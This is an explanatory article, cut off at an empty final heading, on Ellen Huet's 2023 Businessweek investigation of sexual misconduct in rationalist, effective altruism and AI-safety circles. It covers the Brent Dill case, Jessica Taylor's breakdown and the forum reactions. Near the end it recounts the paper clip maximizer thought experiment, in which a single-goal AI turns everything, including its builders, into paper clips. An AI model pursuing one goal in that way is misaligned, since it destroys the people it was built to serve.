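# Ellen Huet's 2023 Businessweek investigation of sexual misconduct in the effective altruism and AI-risk communities

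## The communities, the collapse of FTX and the first allegations

On 7 March 2023 Bloomberg Businessweek published Ellen Huet's investigation into sexual misconduct in a social circle, centred on the San Francisco Bay Area, whose members worry that artificial intelligence could wipe out humanity. Eight women told Huet that harassment and abuse were common there, and Huet argued that fear of an AI catastrophe had helped to excuse it. The people she wrote about include AI safety researchers and people who call themselves rationalists or effective altruists, and many are all three.

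### Rationalists, effective altruists and AI safety researchers

The rationalists are a community that grew around the writing of Eliezer Yudkowsky and the online forum LessWrong. They study how human judgement goes wrong and try to correct for it. Yudkowsky persuaded many of them that a machine much cleverer than its makers would be extremely dangerous unless its goals matched theirs. Two Berkeley organisations are central to the community. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, works on the danger from AI, and the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) teaches reasoning techniques at workshops.

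Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible with money and careers. Its early followers concentrated on global poverty, where donors can compare charities by the lives they save per dollar. Similar reasoning drew them to AI. Extinction would kill everyone alive and prevent all future lives, so even a small reduction in its probability seemed to do a lot of good for the money. EA organisations therefore recommended careers in AI safety, which is research to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, and EA donors funded the work. Rationalists had been discussing the problem for years, and the two communities came to overlap.

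Effective altruism has no membership list. Charlotte Alter, who investigated the movement for TIME in February 2023, counted more than 6,000 attendees at its global conferences in 2022 and at least 371 active chapters in more than 40 countries. A 2020 survey found that the community was more than 70% male, overwhelmingly white and young. The closest thing to a central institution is the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a charity with roots in Oxford. CEA runs the conferences and employs the Community Health team, which receives reports of misconduct and advises on whom to ban from events. In 2023 CEA was legally a project of Effective Ventures (EV), a pair of UK and US charities that housed several EA organisations. CEA also supports the EA Forum, a public discussion site where much of the argument over sexual misconduct took place. The site opened in 2014, according to its *Effective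 Altruism Forum* entry.

In the Bay Area, members' working and private lives overlapped. High rents pushed young researchers and company founders into large shared houses, where residents also held parties and EA events. A few people and organisations controlled the desirable jobs and grants, so a woman who turned a man down might later need his recommendation, or his friend's. An AI researcher using the pseudonym Lucretia, who was one of Alter's sources, later described "hacker houses" in which a handful of men held the lease and had the money and investor connections. Unlike a company, these houses had no human resources department to handle complaints.

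Polyamory, having more than one romantic relationship at a time with the knowledge of everyone involved, was also common, though figures for how common are guesses. A former EA data scientist estimated for TIME that about 30% of effective altruists were polyamorous. Keerthana Gopalakrishnan, a former effective altruist who had lived in San Francisco, put the Bay Area figure at around 60%, compared with 15% or less in the general population.

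### Sam Bankman-Fried's money

The movement's best-known donor was Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. In early November 2022, FTX's customers rushed to withdraw their deposits. The exchange could not pay them and filed for bankruptcy on 11 November. Much of the missing money had gone to Alameda Research, a trading firm that Bankman-Fried also owned. A New York jury convicted him of fraud a year later.

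Sam Bankman-Fried had presented his fortune, estimated at $24 billion earlier in 2022, as a means of doing good. According to the EA Forum entry on him, the FTX Foundation gave away 1% of the exchange's fees and in February 2022 launched the Future Fund, which made grants and investments. *FTX bankruptcy puts charitable donations in doubt* (Gamboa, 2022) reports that the foundation and related nonprofits had, by the foundation's own count, donated $190 million, and that the Future Fund had announced plans for another $100 million. On 10 November, Beckstead (2022) told grantees in *The FTX Future Fund Team Has Resigned* that the fund would probably be unable to honour its commitments. The staff gave possible "deception or dishonesty" at FTX as a reason for leaving, according to *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (Reynolds, 2022). People who had planned a year's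 work around a grant also faced the possibility that a bankruptcy court could reclaim money they had already spent.

Bankman-Fried had also invested in the AI industry. Anthropic, an AI company with a declared focus on safety, announced a $580 million funding round that he led. His colleagues Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh and the investor Jaan Tallinn also invested. FTX paid $500 million for an 8% stake in the company, according to the cryptocurrency outlet Unchained. The bankruptcy estate later agreed to sell two-thirds of that stake for $884 million.

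The collapse made EA a subject for reporters who had never covered charity. Three days after the filing, Kahn (2022) wrote in Fortune that it had destroyed the money and called into question the philosophy behind Bankman-Fried's giving. He had taken customers' deposits while professing to maximise the good, so it was natural to ask what other misconduct the movement's members had overlooked in people who professed the same. Some women in EA were already asking this about sexual misconduct.

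### Gopalakrishnan's post

Within days of the bankruptcy, Gopalakrishnan published *Women and Effective Altruism* on the EA Forum. She had discovered EA as a student in India and since attended its gatherings in New York and San Francisco. She wrote that men there pressed women to become polyamorous, and that some of them controlled funding, so refusing them had "real downsides". In an edit, she added that she had experienced this more than three times in less than a year. She wanted organisations to keep conflicts of interest out of grants and appointments, bar organisers who used EA events to pursue women, and deal with retaliation after a rejection. She also wanted more women to go to the police instead of leaving assault cases to arbitration inside the community.

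One commenter called the post bigoted because it tied predatory behaviour to polyamory. Another downvoted it, arguing that mixing observations with policy proposals would "pollute the epistemic environment", meaning it would make the subject harder to think about clearly, and judged the post "net-negative" for solving the problem. Several people objected to her using romances among FTX's leadership as an example.

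Other criticism addressed her proposals. One reader pointed out that a ban on appointing people with a partner in the organisation would fall mostly on women, because women were the minority. In a group of 70 men and 30 women, for example, fifteen couples would include half of the women but only about a fifth of the men. The reader suggested that partners should instead stay out of decisions about each other.

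Not all the replies were harsh. Some women wrote that they had seen the same things or worse, others that EA had always treated them well, and staff from CEA and the New York group offered help. Gopalakrishnan still took the post down. On 20 November, Haupt (2022) opened the thread *What happened to the "Women and Effective Altruism" post?*, where Gopalakrishnan explained that the replies had felt "mob-like" and that she had felt increasingly unsafe posting under her own name. She had hoped to prompt action from inside the movement but had concluded that none would come.

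Readers then argued over Gopalakrishnan's description of the post as "heavily downvoted", since an archived copy showed a net score of +64 on more than 200 votes. She replied that she had meant it received many downvotes, about 75 as she remembered. If every vote had counted for one point, the score would imply roughly 70 downvotes, so her recollection is plausible even though most votes were upvotes. She objected to having to defend a single adverb when she was reporting harassment. Before leaving the original discussion, she had mentioned that she and others "might be talking to journalists".

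### The TIME investigation

Alter's article appeared in TIME on 3 February 2023. She had interviewed more than 30 current and former effective altruists and people who lived among them. Seven women, including Gopalakrishnan, described misconduct ranging from harassment and coercion to sexual assault. Most of the incidents took place in the Bay Area, but some were in three other states and overseas. Many of the women asked for anonymity because so few people controlled careers in EA, and many asked Alter not to name the men.

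Sonia Joseph, who did give her name, said that in 2018, when she was a 22-year-old student starting out in AI research, a prominent man in the field nearly twice her age told her over dinner that "pedophilic relationships" were a good way to pass on knowledge. She felt that he was grooming her. Her roommate confirmed that Joseph had described the conversation. A second woman, who had dated the same man, alleged that he once attempted a sexual act on her while she was asleep. Another woman said that an older man with senior roles at EA-aligned organisations had recruited her into a polyamorous relationship while she was an undergraduate, after they met at a conference where he was speaking. An influential figure in EA had one woman flown to Britain for a job interview and put her up in his own home, where, she said, he told her that he needed to masturbate before seeing her. (That account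 later led to the resignation of Owen Cotton-Barratt from the board of EV's UK charity and to an outside investigation.)

The longest account concerned a shared house in San Francisco, where about a third of the residents were effective altruists. In late 2021, a former girlfriend of the man who helped run the house accused him of sexual misconduct. His female co-leader said he had once climbed into her bed without consent, and she asked him to step down. He denied both allegations and said the co-leader was using them to keep control of the house. The other residents debated the matter in a shared document. One of them reasoned that between 1% and 10% of people have committed sexual assault, depending on the definition, so the chance of living with an offender was between 27% and 96%.

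Those figures are correct for 31 people drawn at random. If each has a 1% chance of being an offender, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99³¹, or 27%, and at 10% it is 1 − 0.9³¹, or 96%. But the calculation ignores the specific accusations that two women in the house had made against one man. The residents then brought in an informal mediator. Both women recalled that she dwelt on the damage to the man's career and discouraged them from going to the police. The mediator told Alter that she believed the women, that they had misrepresented her words, and that she often advises against police involvement because it can retraumatise people. The man resigned as co-leader. Both women said they had filed police reports, and the police confirmed that two reports existed.

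The women blamed the problem on EA's mostly male membership, overlapping professional ties, polyamorous subculture and overlap with the rationalists. They also thought the movement's high purpose shielded its members from moral criticism. Julia Wise had handled such complaints at CEA for seven years and received roughly 20 a year, ranging from uncomfortable comments to serious allegations. She doubted that the movement itself was responsible and asked how anyone could tell "a community problem versus what is a Bay Area problem".

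That number cannot settle the matter either way. A comparison would require knowing how common such incidents are in a similar population and how many go unreported, and Alter had neither figure. She corroborated the women's accounts with people they had confided in soon afterwards and with documents and screenshots from the time. This makes it unlikely that the women invented their accounts later, but it doesn't show how many other cases there were. Lucretia placed most of the blame on Silicon Valley, with its investor money, house parties and drugs, and wrote that she had since found a welcoming AI research community in another city, which gives some support to Wise's doubt.

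The Community Health team responded to the article case by case on the EA Forum. It contested few of the events, and most of its objections concerned how close the people involved were to EA. The man who ran the San Francisco house and the mediator had each last attended an EA conference about five years earlier, and the team said it had never referred anyone to the mediator. One of the other accounts resembled an earlier public accusation against a former member of the rationalist community, whom CEA had banned from its events for almost five years.

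The team also said in its reply that it had heard concerns about the man in the house about a year before the article, and had decided not to admit him to any more CEA events. It had not heard about the undergraduate whom an older man drew into a polyamorous relationship, or about the residents' shared document. The team's job was to receive complaints, yet it had missed part of what seven women were willing to tell a reporter. Gopalakrishnan then asked whether CFAR had used the same mediator, as she had heard, and the team replied that it knew nothing about CFAR's processes.

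Huet's article followed a month later, and she publicly credited Alter's work. According to her *Selected Writing*, Huet was a technology reporter at Bloomberg who had already investigated OneTaste, which sold courses built around female orgasm, and the failed juicer start-up Juicero, and had hosted a podcast series on the office-rental company WeWork. She focused on the people within and around effective altruism who feared AI most, whereas Alter had written about the movement as a whole.

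## What the article alleged and on what testimony

Huet (March 2023) appears under several headlines, including *Effective Altruism's Problems Go Beyond Sam Bankman-Fried* and *The Real-Life Consequences of Silicon Valley's AI Obsession*. Huet alleged that sexual harassment and abuse were common among rationalists, effective altruists and AI safety researchers, that women who complained suffered for it while the community protected the men, and that members excused all this by pointing to the danger of an AI catastrophe. She relied mostly on interviews, though CFAR's published statements support part of what she wrote about the protection of accused men.

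Huet described the eight women as coming from all levels of the community. Five women alleged that men in the community had committed sexual assault or misconduct against them. Some of her sources gave their names, and other women spoke anonymously. Sonia Joseph, who had already spoken to TIME, had moved to the Bay Area for a career in AI. Angela Pang, who was 28, had got to know rationalists through the question-and-answer site Quora. Jacqueline Bryk is a writer on the edge of the rationalist community, and Rochelle Shen is a start-up founder who used to run a group house.

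Huet also quoted two disillusioned insiders, the former rationalist Qiaochu Yuan and the former CEA chief executive Larissa Hesketh-Rowe. Her written sources included a CFAR committee's summary of complaints against a volunteer named Brent Dill, LessWrong posts by the former MIRI researcher Jessica Taylor, and the forum post that Gopalakrishnan had taken down.

### How common the misconduct was

The incidents vary widely in seriousness. Bryk said a prominent rationalist once told her she was a "5-year-old in a hot 20-year-old's body". Gopalakrishnan described men with partners who propositioned her at EA meetups and lectured her on how outdated monogamy was. Several women told Huet that influential older men used the acceptance of polyamory and large age gaps to get more partners. Huet wrote that neither is harmful in itself.

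Joseph's account is the most detailed. One rationalist introduced her to another as "perfect ratbait" ("rat" is short for rationalist). TIME had already reported her dinner with an older man who defended sexual relationships between adults and children. Huet added that others had encouraged Joseph to meet him because of his connections. Joseph said he followed her home afterwards, insisted on staying and slept on her living-room floor, and that she felt unsafe until he left in the morning. She later dated an AI researcher, whom she accuses of sexual misconduct, and filed a report with the San Francisco police. Pang said someone in the community had assaulted her. A woman who asked for anonymity said a prominent AI researcher had sexually abused her.

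Huet concluded from these interviews that harassment and abuse were "distressingly common". The interviews are good evidence that several women had such experiences, but they can't show how common the experiences were. Huet did not explain how she found the eight. A reporter who looks for women with complaints will find some in any community of several thousand people, whether one woman in fifty has a complaint or one in three. Like Alter at TIME, she had no figures for a comparable group, such as women at other Bay Area start-ups.

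Joseph and Gopalakrishnan appear in both Huet's article and TIME's, so Huet's eight women and TIME's seven cannot be counted as fifteen separate people. Because many of the other sources are anonymous, readers cannot tell how many more appear in both.

### What happened to women who complained

Women who went to the police or to mediators in the community told Huet that people branded them trouble and ostracised them. Joseph said that her allegations split the community and that people questioned her mental health to discredit her. She moved to Canada, where she kept working in AI. The anonymous woman who accused a prominent researcher said that after she confronted him, employers withdrew job offers, and organisers cancelled her conference talks and took back invitations to AI events. She also said that one person suggested she kill herself.

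Shen said that a mediator handling an allegation of sexual misconduct repeatedly told Shen to think about the possible repercussions for the man. "You don't want to ruin his career," Shen recalled her saying. Pang said that the man at first admitted he had done wrong and later denied it. She said that everyone believed her, but that this "wasn't enough", because nobody cared enough to act on it.

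Some of this could be checked. Withdrawn job offers usually leave emails behind, for example, but Huet did not say whether she had seen any. She also did not say whether the police investigated Joseph's report, dropped it or passed it to prosecutors, though filing it shows that Joseph was willing to make her accusation to the authorities.

Huet, like Alter, granted anonymity to women who feared retaliation. The fear was reasonable because much of the field's money came from a few donors. One of the largest was Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Huet reported that its grants to causes focused on the long-term future, including AI, grew from $2 million in 2015 to more than $100 million in 2021.

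Almost all the accused men are unnamed as well, so outsiders cannot tell whether two stories concern the same man, how close he was to the community, or whether any organisation had already acted against him. An unnamed man also has no occasion to give his side in public. Dill is the only accused man Huet said she had asked for comment, and he did not respond.

### The case of Brent Dill

Dill's is the one case that outsiders can follow in documents. His first LessWrong comments date from 2012, and two years later he joined a shared house of rationalists in Berkeley. In March 2019, CFAR published a long account of its dealings with him. He had attended two of its workshops and helped at three other events as a volunteer or contractor. Several staff members found him manipulative and had kept him away from some events, but CFAR had no consistent policy. It let him help at a 2017 programme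 for high-school students, where he invited a minor to leave early and join him at the Burning Man festival. Other staff stepped in, but the student had already decided not to go. After that, CFAR kept Dill out of its youth programmes but not its other events.

In January 2018, one of Dill's former partners took allegations of abuse to the Alumni Community Disputes Council. CFAR had appointed this panel of one employee and two outside volunteers to hear disputes and advise on access to its events. In April the panel recommended against banning Dill, and CFAR's leaders agreed. According to CFAR, its leaders did not know that anyone had alleged abuse, because the panel had left the allegations out of its report for privacy reasons. Dill went to two more CFAR parties after the complaint. In CFAR's August newsletter, staff still invited alumni to bring disputes to the panel.

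The allegations became public in September 2018, in three posts on Medium. Two former partners said that Dill had used drugs and emotional manipulation to pressure them into extreme sadomasochistic scenes that went far beyond what they were comfortable with. Both had been 19, according to Huet, and he was about twice their age. The panel responded by emailing a summary of its earlier investigation to people in the community. Huet quoted its conclusion that Dill was "aligned with CFAR's goals and strategy and should be seen as an ally".

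Two days after that email, CFAR disbanded the panel, apologised, and banned Dill until someone could properly review the panel's recommendation. CFAR said that in the email the panel had used the accuser's name, presented a narrow decision about access to events as a verdict on Dill and on every accusation against him, and wrongly claimed to know already about everything in the three posts. It added that the ban was a precaution and "not a statement of judgment".

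In its March 2019 account, CFAR called the allegations credible and wrote that it believed Dill had physically, sexually and emotionally abused at least two of his partners. It said the panel's report had repeated Dill's stories about himself almost word for word and "largely read like a pro-Brent press release", and that the leadership should have noticed this. CFAR also described Dill's work at its events, which it had not mentioned the previous September.

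Huet wrote that after an outcry CFAR apologised for its "terribly inadequate" response, disbanded the committee and banned Dill. All three steps date from September 2018, but the quoted words come from the account six months later, where they refer to the leadership's original acceptance of the panel's report. Combining the two makes CFAR look franker in September than it was, though it doesn't change the substance of what Huet reported.

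The case strongly supports Huet's claim that the community protected accused men. Eight months passed between the complaint and the ban, and CFAR acted only once the accusations were public. It blamed its own poor procedures and judgment rather than loyalty to a cause. The panel, it said, had not researched how to investigate abuse and had no policy on when to contact other former partners to look for a pattern. Staff had spent little time on vetting volunteers and guests, and some felt that Dill had manipulated them into ignoring their own reactions. CFAR knew of no serious harm from Dill's contact with it, but many people had told it that they met him at its events or trusted him more because they saw him there. CFAR had reason to prefer admitting incompetence to admitting favouritism, but it also disclosed a great deal that it could have kept quiet about.

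### The AI catastrophe as an excuse

Huet's most distinctive claim is that opportunists used the prospect of doom to excuse abuse, and two of the women described this directly. Joseph said that when she asked about stories of misconduct by male leaders, her peers dismissed the behavior as minor character flaws that mattered little compared with the threat from AI. The anonymous woman who accused a prominent researcher said people told her that her allegations were holding back AI safety. If both women remember correctly, at least some members made this argument, but two recollections don't establish how many others accepted it.

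The rest of the evidence is less direct. Shen's mediator asked her to consider "the consequences for the community", but a manager or a priest with no concern about AI could say the same to protect a company or a parish. The panel that cleared Dill praised his "heroic responsibility" and his agreement with CFAR's goals. This is more direct, since the panel counted his usefulness to the mission in his favour, but the passages Huet quoted from its summary don't mention AI.

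Yuan's testimony explains how the excuse could work. He was a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley when he began spending time with rationalists in 2013. Once he took seriously the idea that AI could wipe out humanity within 20 years, he dropped out, gave up planning for retirement and drifted away from friends who were not working to prevent it. He told Huet that people who believe they are helping to prevent the end of the world are easy to manipulate, and that the belief "really distorts your ability to care about anything else". Huet, not Yuan, then made the connection to women, writing that this inability to care was most apparent in how they were treated. Yuan was describing the belief's effect on his own life, and nothing Huet quoted from him concerns an assault or a complaint.

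Hesketh-Rowe's remarks relate less directly to sexual misconduct. By then she was chief operating officer of Leverage Research, which a former member had publicly accused of harming the people who worked there. She told Huet that she had never understood how anyone could tell whether their work made AI safer, and that people deferred to high-status members who called the problem vital. Members who defer to high-status men on research priorities may also defer to them when they are accused of misconduct, but Hesketh-Rowe was talking about the research.

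Yuan also described an unspoken sense among rationalists that they were "cosmically significant", the few clever enough to see the truth and save the world. Several people from the community made a related point in interviews for Asterisk's later essay *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* They said that the Sequences, the essays by Yudkowsky that drew many rationalists together, contain the raw material for a cult, though the essay adds that Yudkowsky has shown little interest in leading one. People who think the future depends on their small group have a reason to put up with a lot from its leaders. That makes Huet's explanation plausible, but the same reasoning would apply to a religious sect or a revolutionary party, and it doesn't establish that fear of AI was the usual excuse.

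### Jessica Taylor's breakdown

Huet's main example of psychological harm from this way of thinking is Taylor, a researcher at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, who spent part of the autumn of 2017 in a psychiatric hospital. The example does not involve sexual misconduct. Huet quoted Taylor as writing that she had believed she was "intrinsically evil" and had destroyed parts of the world with "demonic powers".

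Taylor had told this story in two LessWrong posts. In October 2021 she published *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*, which includes the passage about demonic powers. She wrote that MIRI had become so secretive that researchers were not supposed to ask one another what they were working on, and that colleagues discouraged her from publishing an estimate of when advanced AI would arrive, saying open discussion could hasten it. She argued that after more than a year of thinking a blog post might help destroy the world, it was not surprising that she came to believe she could destroy it with her own thoughts. She also wrote that at least three other people in MIRI and CFAR's immediate social circle had spent time in psychiatric institutions. She mentioned two suicides in the wider community, and Huet also reported two, but neither writer showed that work on AI had caused a death.

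Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and one of the best-known rationalist bloggers, offered a competing explanation in the comments. He wrote that Taylor had belonged to a circle around a critic of MIRI and CFAR who taught that ordinary society was corrupt and that people needed to free their minds from it, sometimes with psychedelic drugs. Alexander believed that drugs and paranoia about the two organisations had caused most of the psychotic episodes, and that the circle discouraged people from seeking treatment. He thought MIRI and CFAR were involved mainly because the circle recruited from the people around them. He admitted that he lacked hard evidence for some of this. After speaking to the man, who disagreed, Alexander added an update saying they now agreed that there had been a cluster of related psychoses around 2017 in one part of the community, but not on what had caused it.

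Many readers found Alexander persuasive. Taylor's post fell from above +200 votes before his comment to +61 by the time she replied in December, when his comment stood at +382. Huet quoted a sentence from that reply, *Occupational Infohazards*, in which Taylor wrote that fantasies of being the devil would be megalomania in "an ordinary patient" but followed naturally from her surroundings. She argued that thinking about AIs that torture people had been part of her job, because MIRI's leaders considered such outcomes unlikely but terrible enough to matter for strategy. She wrote that the greater harm came from not being able to talk about it.

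She also answered specific points Alexander had made. She had taken psychedelics before she talked much with the man he blamed. Her friends, while in touch with that man, had decided to send her to a psychiatric institution, which seems inconsistent with a general hostility to treatment. Two other people who had been psychotic and knew him well had written that he was not the main cause. She also knew of at least two former MIRI employees who had suffered psychosis without having much contact with him.

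Nate Soares, Taylor's former boss at MIRI, replied under that post, in the discussion headed *Experimental Two-Axis Voting*, that he found many of her claims "rooted in truth, but weirdly distorted". Taylor acknowledged there that the man was her friend and that she had a motive to stop people from singling him out, which had probably made her write more like a lawyer. She still did not think he was a primary cause.

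Neither side can settle the question from memory. Taylor's explanation accounts for the content of her delusions more convincingly than for their cause. Someone who spends her working day thinking about AI and hell may well have delusions about hell when she becomes psychotic, whatever made her psychotic. By her own account, the episode began three to four months after she left MIRI, following a psychedelic trip and three nights without sleep. Stress from the job could also have contributed, and Alexander's comment doesn't rule that out.

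Huet mentioned the psychedelics but left out the other explanation and the months between the job and the breakdown. She also wrote that Taylor was in hospital for three weeks, whereas Taylor described one to two weeks in hospital and two more in a halfway house. Taylor's overall view of MIRI was less bleak than Huet's passage suggests. Taylor wrote that working there had been good for her career and that she was not sad to have chosen it over Google.

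### The paper clip maximizer

Huet ended with a thought experiment that AI safety researchers use to explain their worries. Someone tells a very capable AI to make as many paper clips as possible. The AI doesn't hate people, but it has no other goal, so it turns everything it can reach into paper clips, including the people who built it.

Huet argued that the community had come to resemble the AI it feared, because its members pursued the single goal of saving the world from AI and treated harm to women as "collateral damage". She wrote that few of them seemed to notice the resemblance, and she expected the problem to grow as AI became more powerful and the stakes seemed higher.

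The comparison to a paper clip maximizer fits the reasoning that Joseph and the anonymous woman reported. If preventing extinction outweighs everything else, it also outweighs almost any harm done by a researcher who might help prevent it. The comparison fits the other cases less well. A maximizer has only one goal, whereas Shen's mediator was worried about a man's career and CFAR's staff had befriended Dill. People in many institutions have covered up abuse from ordinary motives like these.

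## How community members and organisations responded

Rationalists and effective altruists responded to Huet's article mostly in two discussions on their own forums, both opened by critics of the communities. The person who posted it on LessWrong called the allegations damning and predicted that readers would respond with "minimization and denial". The EA Forum discussion, *Abuse in LessWrong and rationalist communities in Bloomberg*, began soon afterwards. Few commenters on either forum disputed that the events had happened. Most of those who criticised the article objected to what Huet left out or the conclusions she drew.

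### Men the communities had already banned

Several commenters believed they recognised one of the men Huet had not named, and said organisers had barred him from rationalist and EA events years before. The identification was a guess, though CEA had mentioned a similar ban in its response to TIME. The commenters thought Huet's omission of such bans misled readers into believing the accused men had kept their standing. She did report that CFAR had banned Dill. One commenter, who had later banned Dill from LessWrong too, for "related patterns of argumentation and misbehavior" rather than directly for the allegations, asked how that could count as denial.

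Critics replied that the other man's ban had not kept him out. In 2020 he was invited to speak at an unofficial online meetup, and nobody objected when the announcement appeared on LessWrong. The organiser lived in another country, and nobody was responsible for telling organisers of such events about bans. A prominent rationalist later apologised for helping to ostracise him and wanted him back at meetups. The rationalist now thought that resentment of the man's intense criticism of the community had helped to drive him out. Informal bans can silence critics, so the worry is fair, but the apology, as quoted on the EA Forum, discusses his yelling and allegedly manipulative way of talking and doesn't mention sexual misconduct.

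Another commenter explained why the known bans reveal little about the other cases. A woman is more likely to let a reporter print identifying details if the community took her side than if people retaliated against her, so the cases readers can recognise will tend to be the ones the community handled best. Ivy, a frequent commenter who defended EA, answered that women may stay anonymous for other reasons, such as never having reported the incident to anyone in the community. She was right, but nobody in the community would have dealt with those unreported cases. Huet should have mentioned any bans she knew of, but readers still would not have known what happened to the men nobody could identify.

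### Old events, and mostly among rationalists

A commenter who knew the Bay Area scene complained that Huet gave no dates for most incidents and wrote as if they were all ongoing. The commenter also claimed that, as far as they knew, no MIRI researcher had had a psychotic break in about a decade. Others pointed out that Huet had dated Taylor's breakdown to 2017, less than six years earlier, and that Taylor had written about other cases among MIRI employees.

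The complaint about dates is otherwise reasonable. A woman deciding whether to attend a meetup in 2023 would want to know whether the incidents took place in 2013 or 2022. But some were recent. Gopalakrishnan had published her post less than four months before the article, and it described events from the previous year. Someone in touch with several of Huet's sources wrote that those sources now felt safe speaking up because they had left these circles and built separate networks. If women usually wait to speak up until they have left, even an accurate article about a current problem will consist largely of old stories.

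Some people on each forum suggested that the matter concerned the other community more. When a LessWrong user suggested that the post might be more relevant on the EA Forum, an effective altruist replied, "please don't try and pin this on us". On the EA Forum, Ivy asked the moderators to pin a notice saying that the article was mostly about rationalists, though she later withdrew the request.

Angela Pang, one of the women Huet named, partly agreed with Ivy. She wrote in the EA Forum discussion that her complaint was much more with rationalist culture than with CEA, and that she considered most of EA quite respectful, though she had also seen sexual harassment at an EA conference. Another woman, who said she dealt only with effective altruists, had been demoralised by casual sexism among them and found remarks like "ratbait" very familiar. Dill's and Pang's cases belong mainly to the rationalists,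 but Huet was writing about people who shared houses, employers and donors across the two movements, and the distinction does little to help a woman who has been harassed.

### Women with other experiences

A woman who researches AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, wrote on LessWrong that she had never experienced anything even close to sexual misconduct in the community. She thought Huet's article was likely "just extremely biased". Someone replied that abusers choose vulnerable and isolated people and are often charming to everyone else, so a colleague can work with one every day and notice nothing. Her experience is some evidence against the idea that nearly every woman in the field experiences harassment, but it doesn't show that Huet's sources were wrong about what happened to them.

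Two other women who research AI disagreed in the same discussion. One said she had suffered abuse in these communities. The other believed the allegations, writing that it was "bad here, as it is everywhere to some degree", but judged the rationalists about as bad as a typical online network. On the EA Forum, Ivy said that she had reported men several times in her five years in EA and supported how the community handled reports. She was tired of women's good experiences counting for less than bad ones.

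A woman from outside the Bay Area wrote in a forum comment that high-status men in both communities had exploited people and used the idea of saving the world to manipulate them. Her comment is the closest to Huet's central claim, and it suggests that the problem was not confined to the Bay Area. However, it is a single unverified account and weaker evidence than Huet's interviews.

One man also tried to discredit a woman Huet had named as a source. He wrote that she had once invented a sexual story about him, though he was not certain he had the right person. He proposed disregarding everything she alleged unless an independent witness supported it. The story he complained of does not appear in Huet's article.

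### The tone of the article and of the replies

Many LessWrong users considered the article a hit piece and downvoted the post. One defended the downvotes as a way to make sure fewer people saw it. This user argued that the community had discussed these cases at length when they first came to light, and that reopening them whenever a hostile journalist wrote about them would give outsiders "a button they can press" to occupy the forum for weeks.

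Another commenter compared calls for an inquiry to asking the Democratic National Committee to investigate the conspiracy theory that its staff trafficked children. On this view, agreeing to investigate would lend credibility to a smear whatever the result. The comparison fails because several women had described what men in these communities did to them, and CFAR had itself called the allegations against Dill credible.

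A better argument was that articles like Huet's probably make community members less candid about abuse. One LessWrong user wanted to publish a full history of the abuse cases they knew about so that newcomers could judge the risk, which the user called "definitely not zero". They said people had avoided writing such accounts mainly because they feared that journalists would quote them out of context. Another user encouraged them to write the history anyway. The fear has some basis, since Huet used Taylor's posts selectively. But CFAR published its most candid account of the Dill case only after his former partners had gone public, so outside pressure can also make organisations more candid.

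The replies themselves alienated some readers. The woman who had suffered abuse wrote that she came to LessWrong for research on how AI systems work internally, and that the comments made her not want to return. "This is how women get driven out of AI," she wrote. One person replied to her that "it is appropriate to minimize things which are in fact minimal". Another reader, who had hoped for empathy, decided from the comments on both forums that EA organisations were probably unsafe places to work. *Why I spoke to Time magazine and my experience as a female*, an EA Forum post by a woman who had talked to Alter, also warned that losing women researchers would hurt the whole field, though its author intended to stay and build communities friendlier to women.

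On the EA Forum, a commenter called fenneko started a similar argument by summing up the reported incidents as "humans are gonna human". Fenneko later explained that this meant the communities did not seem unusually bad, and compared them to New York, where every murder is terrible but the murder rate need not put anyone off moving there. A critic replied that a community can set itself a higher standard than a city, and asked fenneko to imagine how a victim would read the phrase. Fenneko could have argued that the problem was no worse than elsewhere without dismissing it. Several people who shared the doubts about Huet's article urged others to say plainly that they wanted less misconduct.

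### Who could have acted

Fenneko also asked what anyone could have done about the men Huet left unnamed. Huet did not report whether Joseph had told others the name of the man she accused, or whether his employer or funders knew of the allegation and kept supporting him.

Institutions that knew of an accusation could do little about it, because neither community has a governing body. CEA can refuse someone entry to its conferences, and the owner of a group house can turn them away, but neither can stop a private donor from funding them or a stranger from inviting them to speak. When a critic on LessWrong called exclusion from a subculture a mild penalty and told the rationalists to raise their standards, another user asked what harsher punishment they could impose, and how. One LessWrong user had not investigated the accusations against the man in the 2020 case and did not think it was the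 community's job to do so while he stayed away.

Pang's comments show these limits most clearly. Huet had quoted her as saying that people believed her but did not care enough. On the forum, Pang wrote that Julia Wise of CEA had handled her case "extremely respectfully" and had wanted to ban the man. Pang had hoped for other options, but CEA was not set up to offer them. He was eventually banned, she said, after other reports came in. She thought she would have come forward far sooner if victims had had more choices and the boundary between EA and the rationalist community had been clear. She was discussing with Wise how to encourage earlier reports, and said she was preparing a joint statement with the man she had accused. Her account is more favourable to CEA than Huet's article would suggest, but it also supports the complaint that good intentions were not enough.

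CEA has good reasons to keep complaints confidential, but a funder that knows only that a ban exists can't judge how serious the conduct was. Commenters brought up a man, unconnected with Huet's article, whom CEA had barred from its events. An organisation he co-founded still received about $50,000 in 2022 from a fund with ties to EA. A defender of the fund said its advisers could recommend grants independently, and that a grant was not an endorsement. Ivy tried to work out from public information what the man had done. She revised her comment about five times as people sent her conflicting accounts, then gave up and wrote that she could no longer blame a funder for going ahead with a grant.

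### The call for an outside investigator

Jason, another EA Forum commenter, wanted an independent firm to find out how much misconduct there was. He would discount an internal report from any organisation with a reason to make itself look good, whether a church or a sports league. He cited a group of 15 to 20 churches that had discovered a sexual predator in one congregation. The group gave everyone who attended any of the churches the contact details of an investigative firm, which promised not to pass on identifying information without permission. The churches committed in advance to publishing the firm's report, with redactions only to protect victims and witnesses.

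If women named the men in confidence to a firm like this, it could also work out whether five complaints concerned five men or one, which journalists and forum users could not do. It could then use fixed criteria to decide which of the men belonged to EA, and check the names against CEA's list of bans.

Ivy objected that outsiders would ask the wrong questions because they would not understand a community spread across workplaces, conferences, courses and parties. She preferred Rethink Priorities, an EA research organisation that had its own survey team and was legally separate from CEA. Jason answered that any competent firm would consult members before writing a survey, and that moving the work from CEA to another EA organisation would do little to make it more credible to the public. He suggested that, at a minimum, an outside firm should hold the data, remove identifying details and check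 the analysis.

Jason's argument was stronger, because an outside firm can learn about a community by asking its members, but an EA organisation cannot make itself an outsider. He also noticed that people disagreed partly because they had different decisions in mind. Huet's article might offer too little evidence to justify sweeping reforms but more than enough to justify paying someone to investigate.

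### Organisations and later writers

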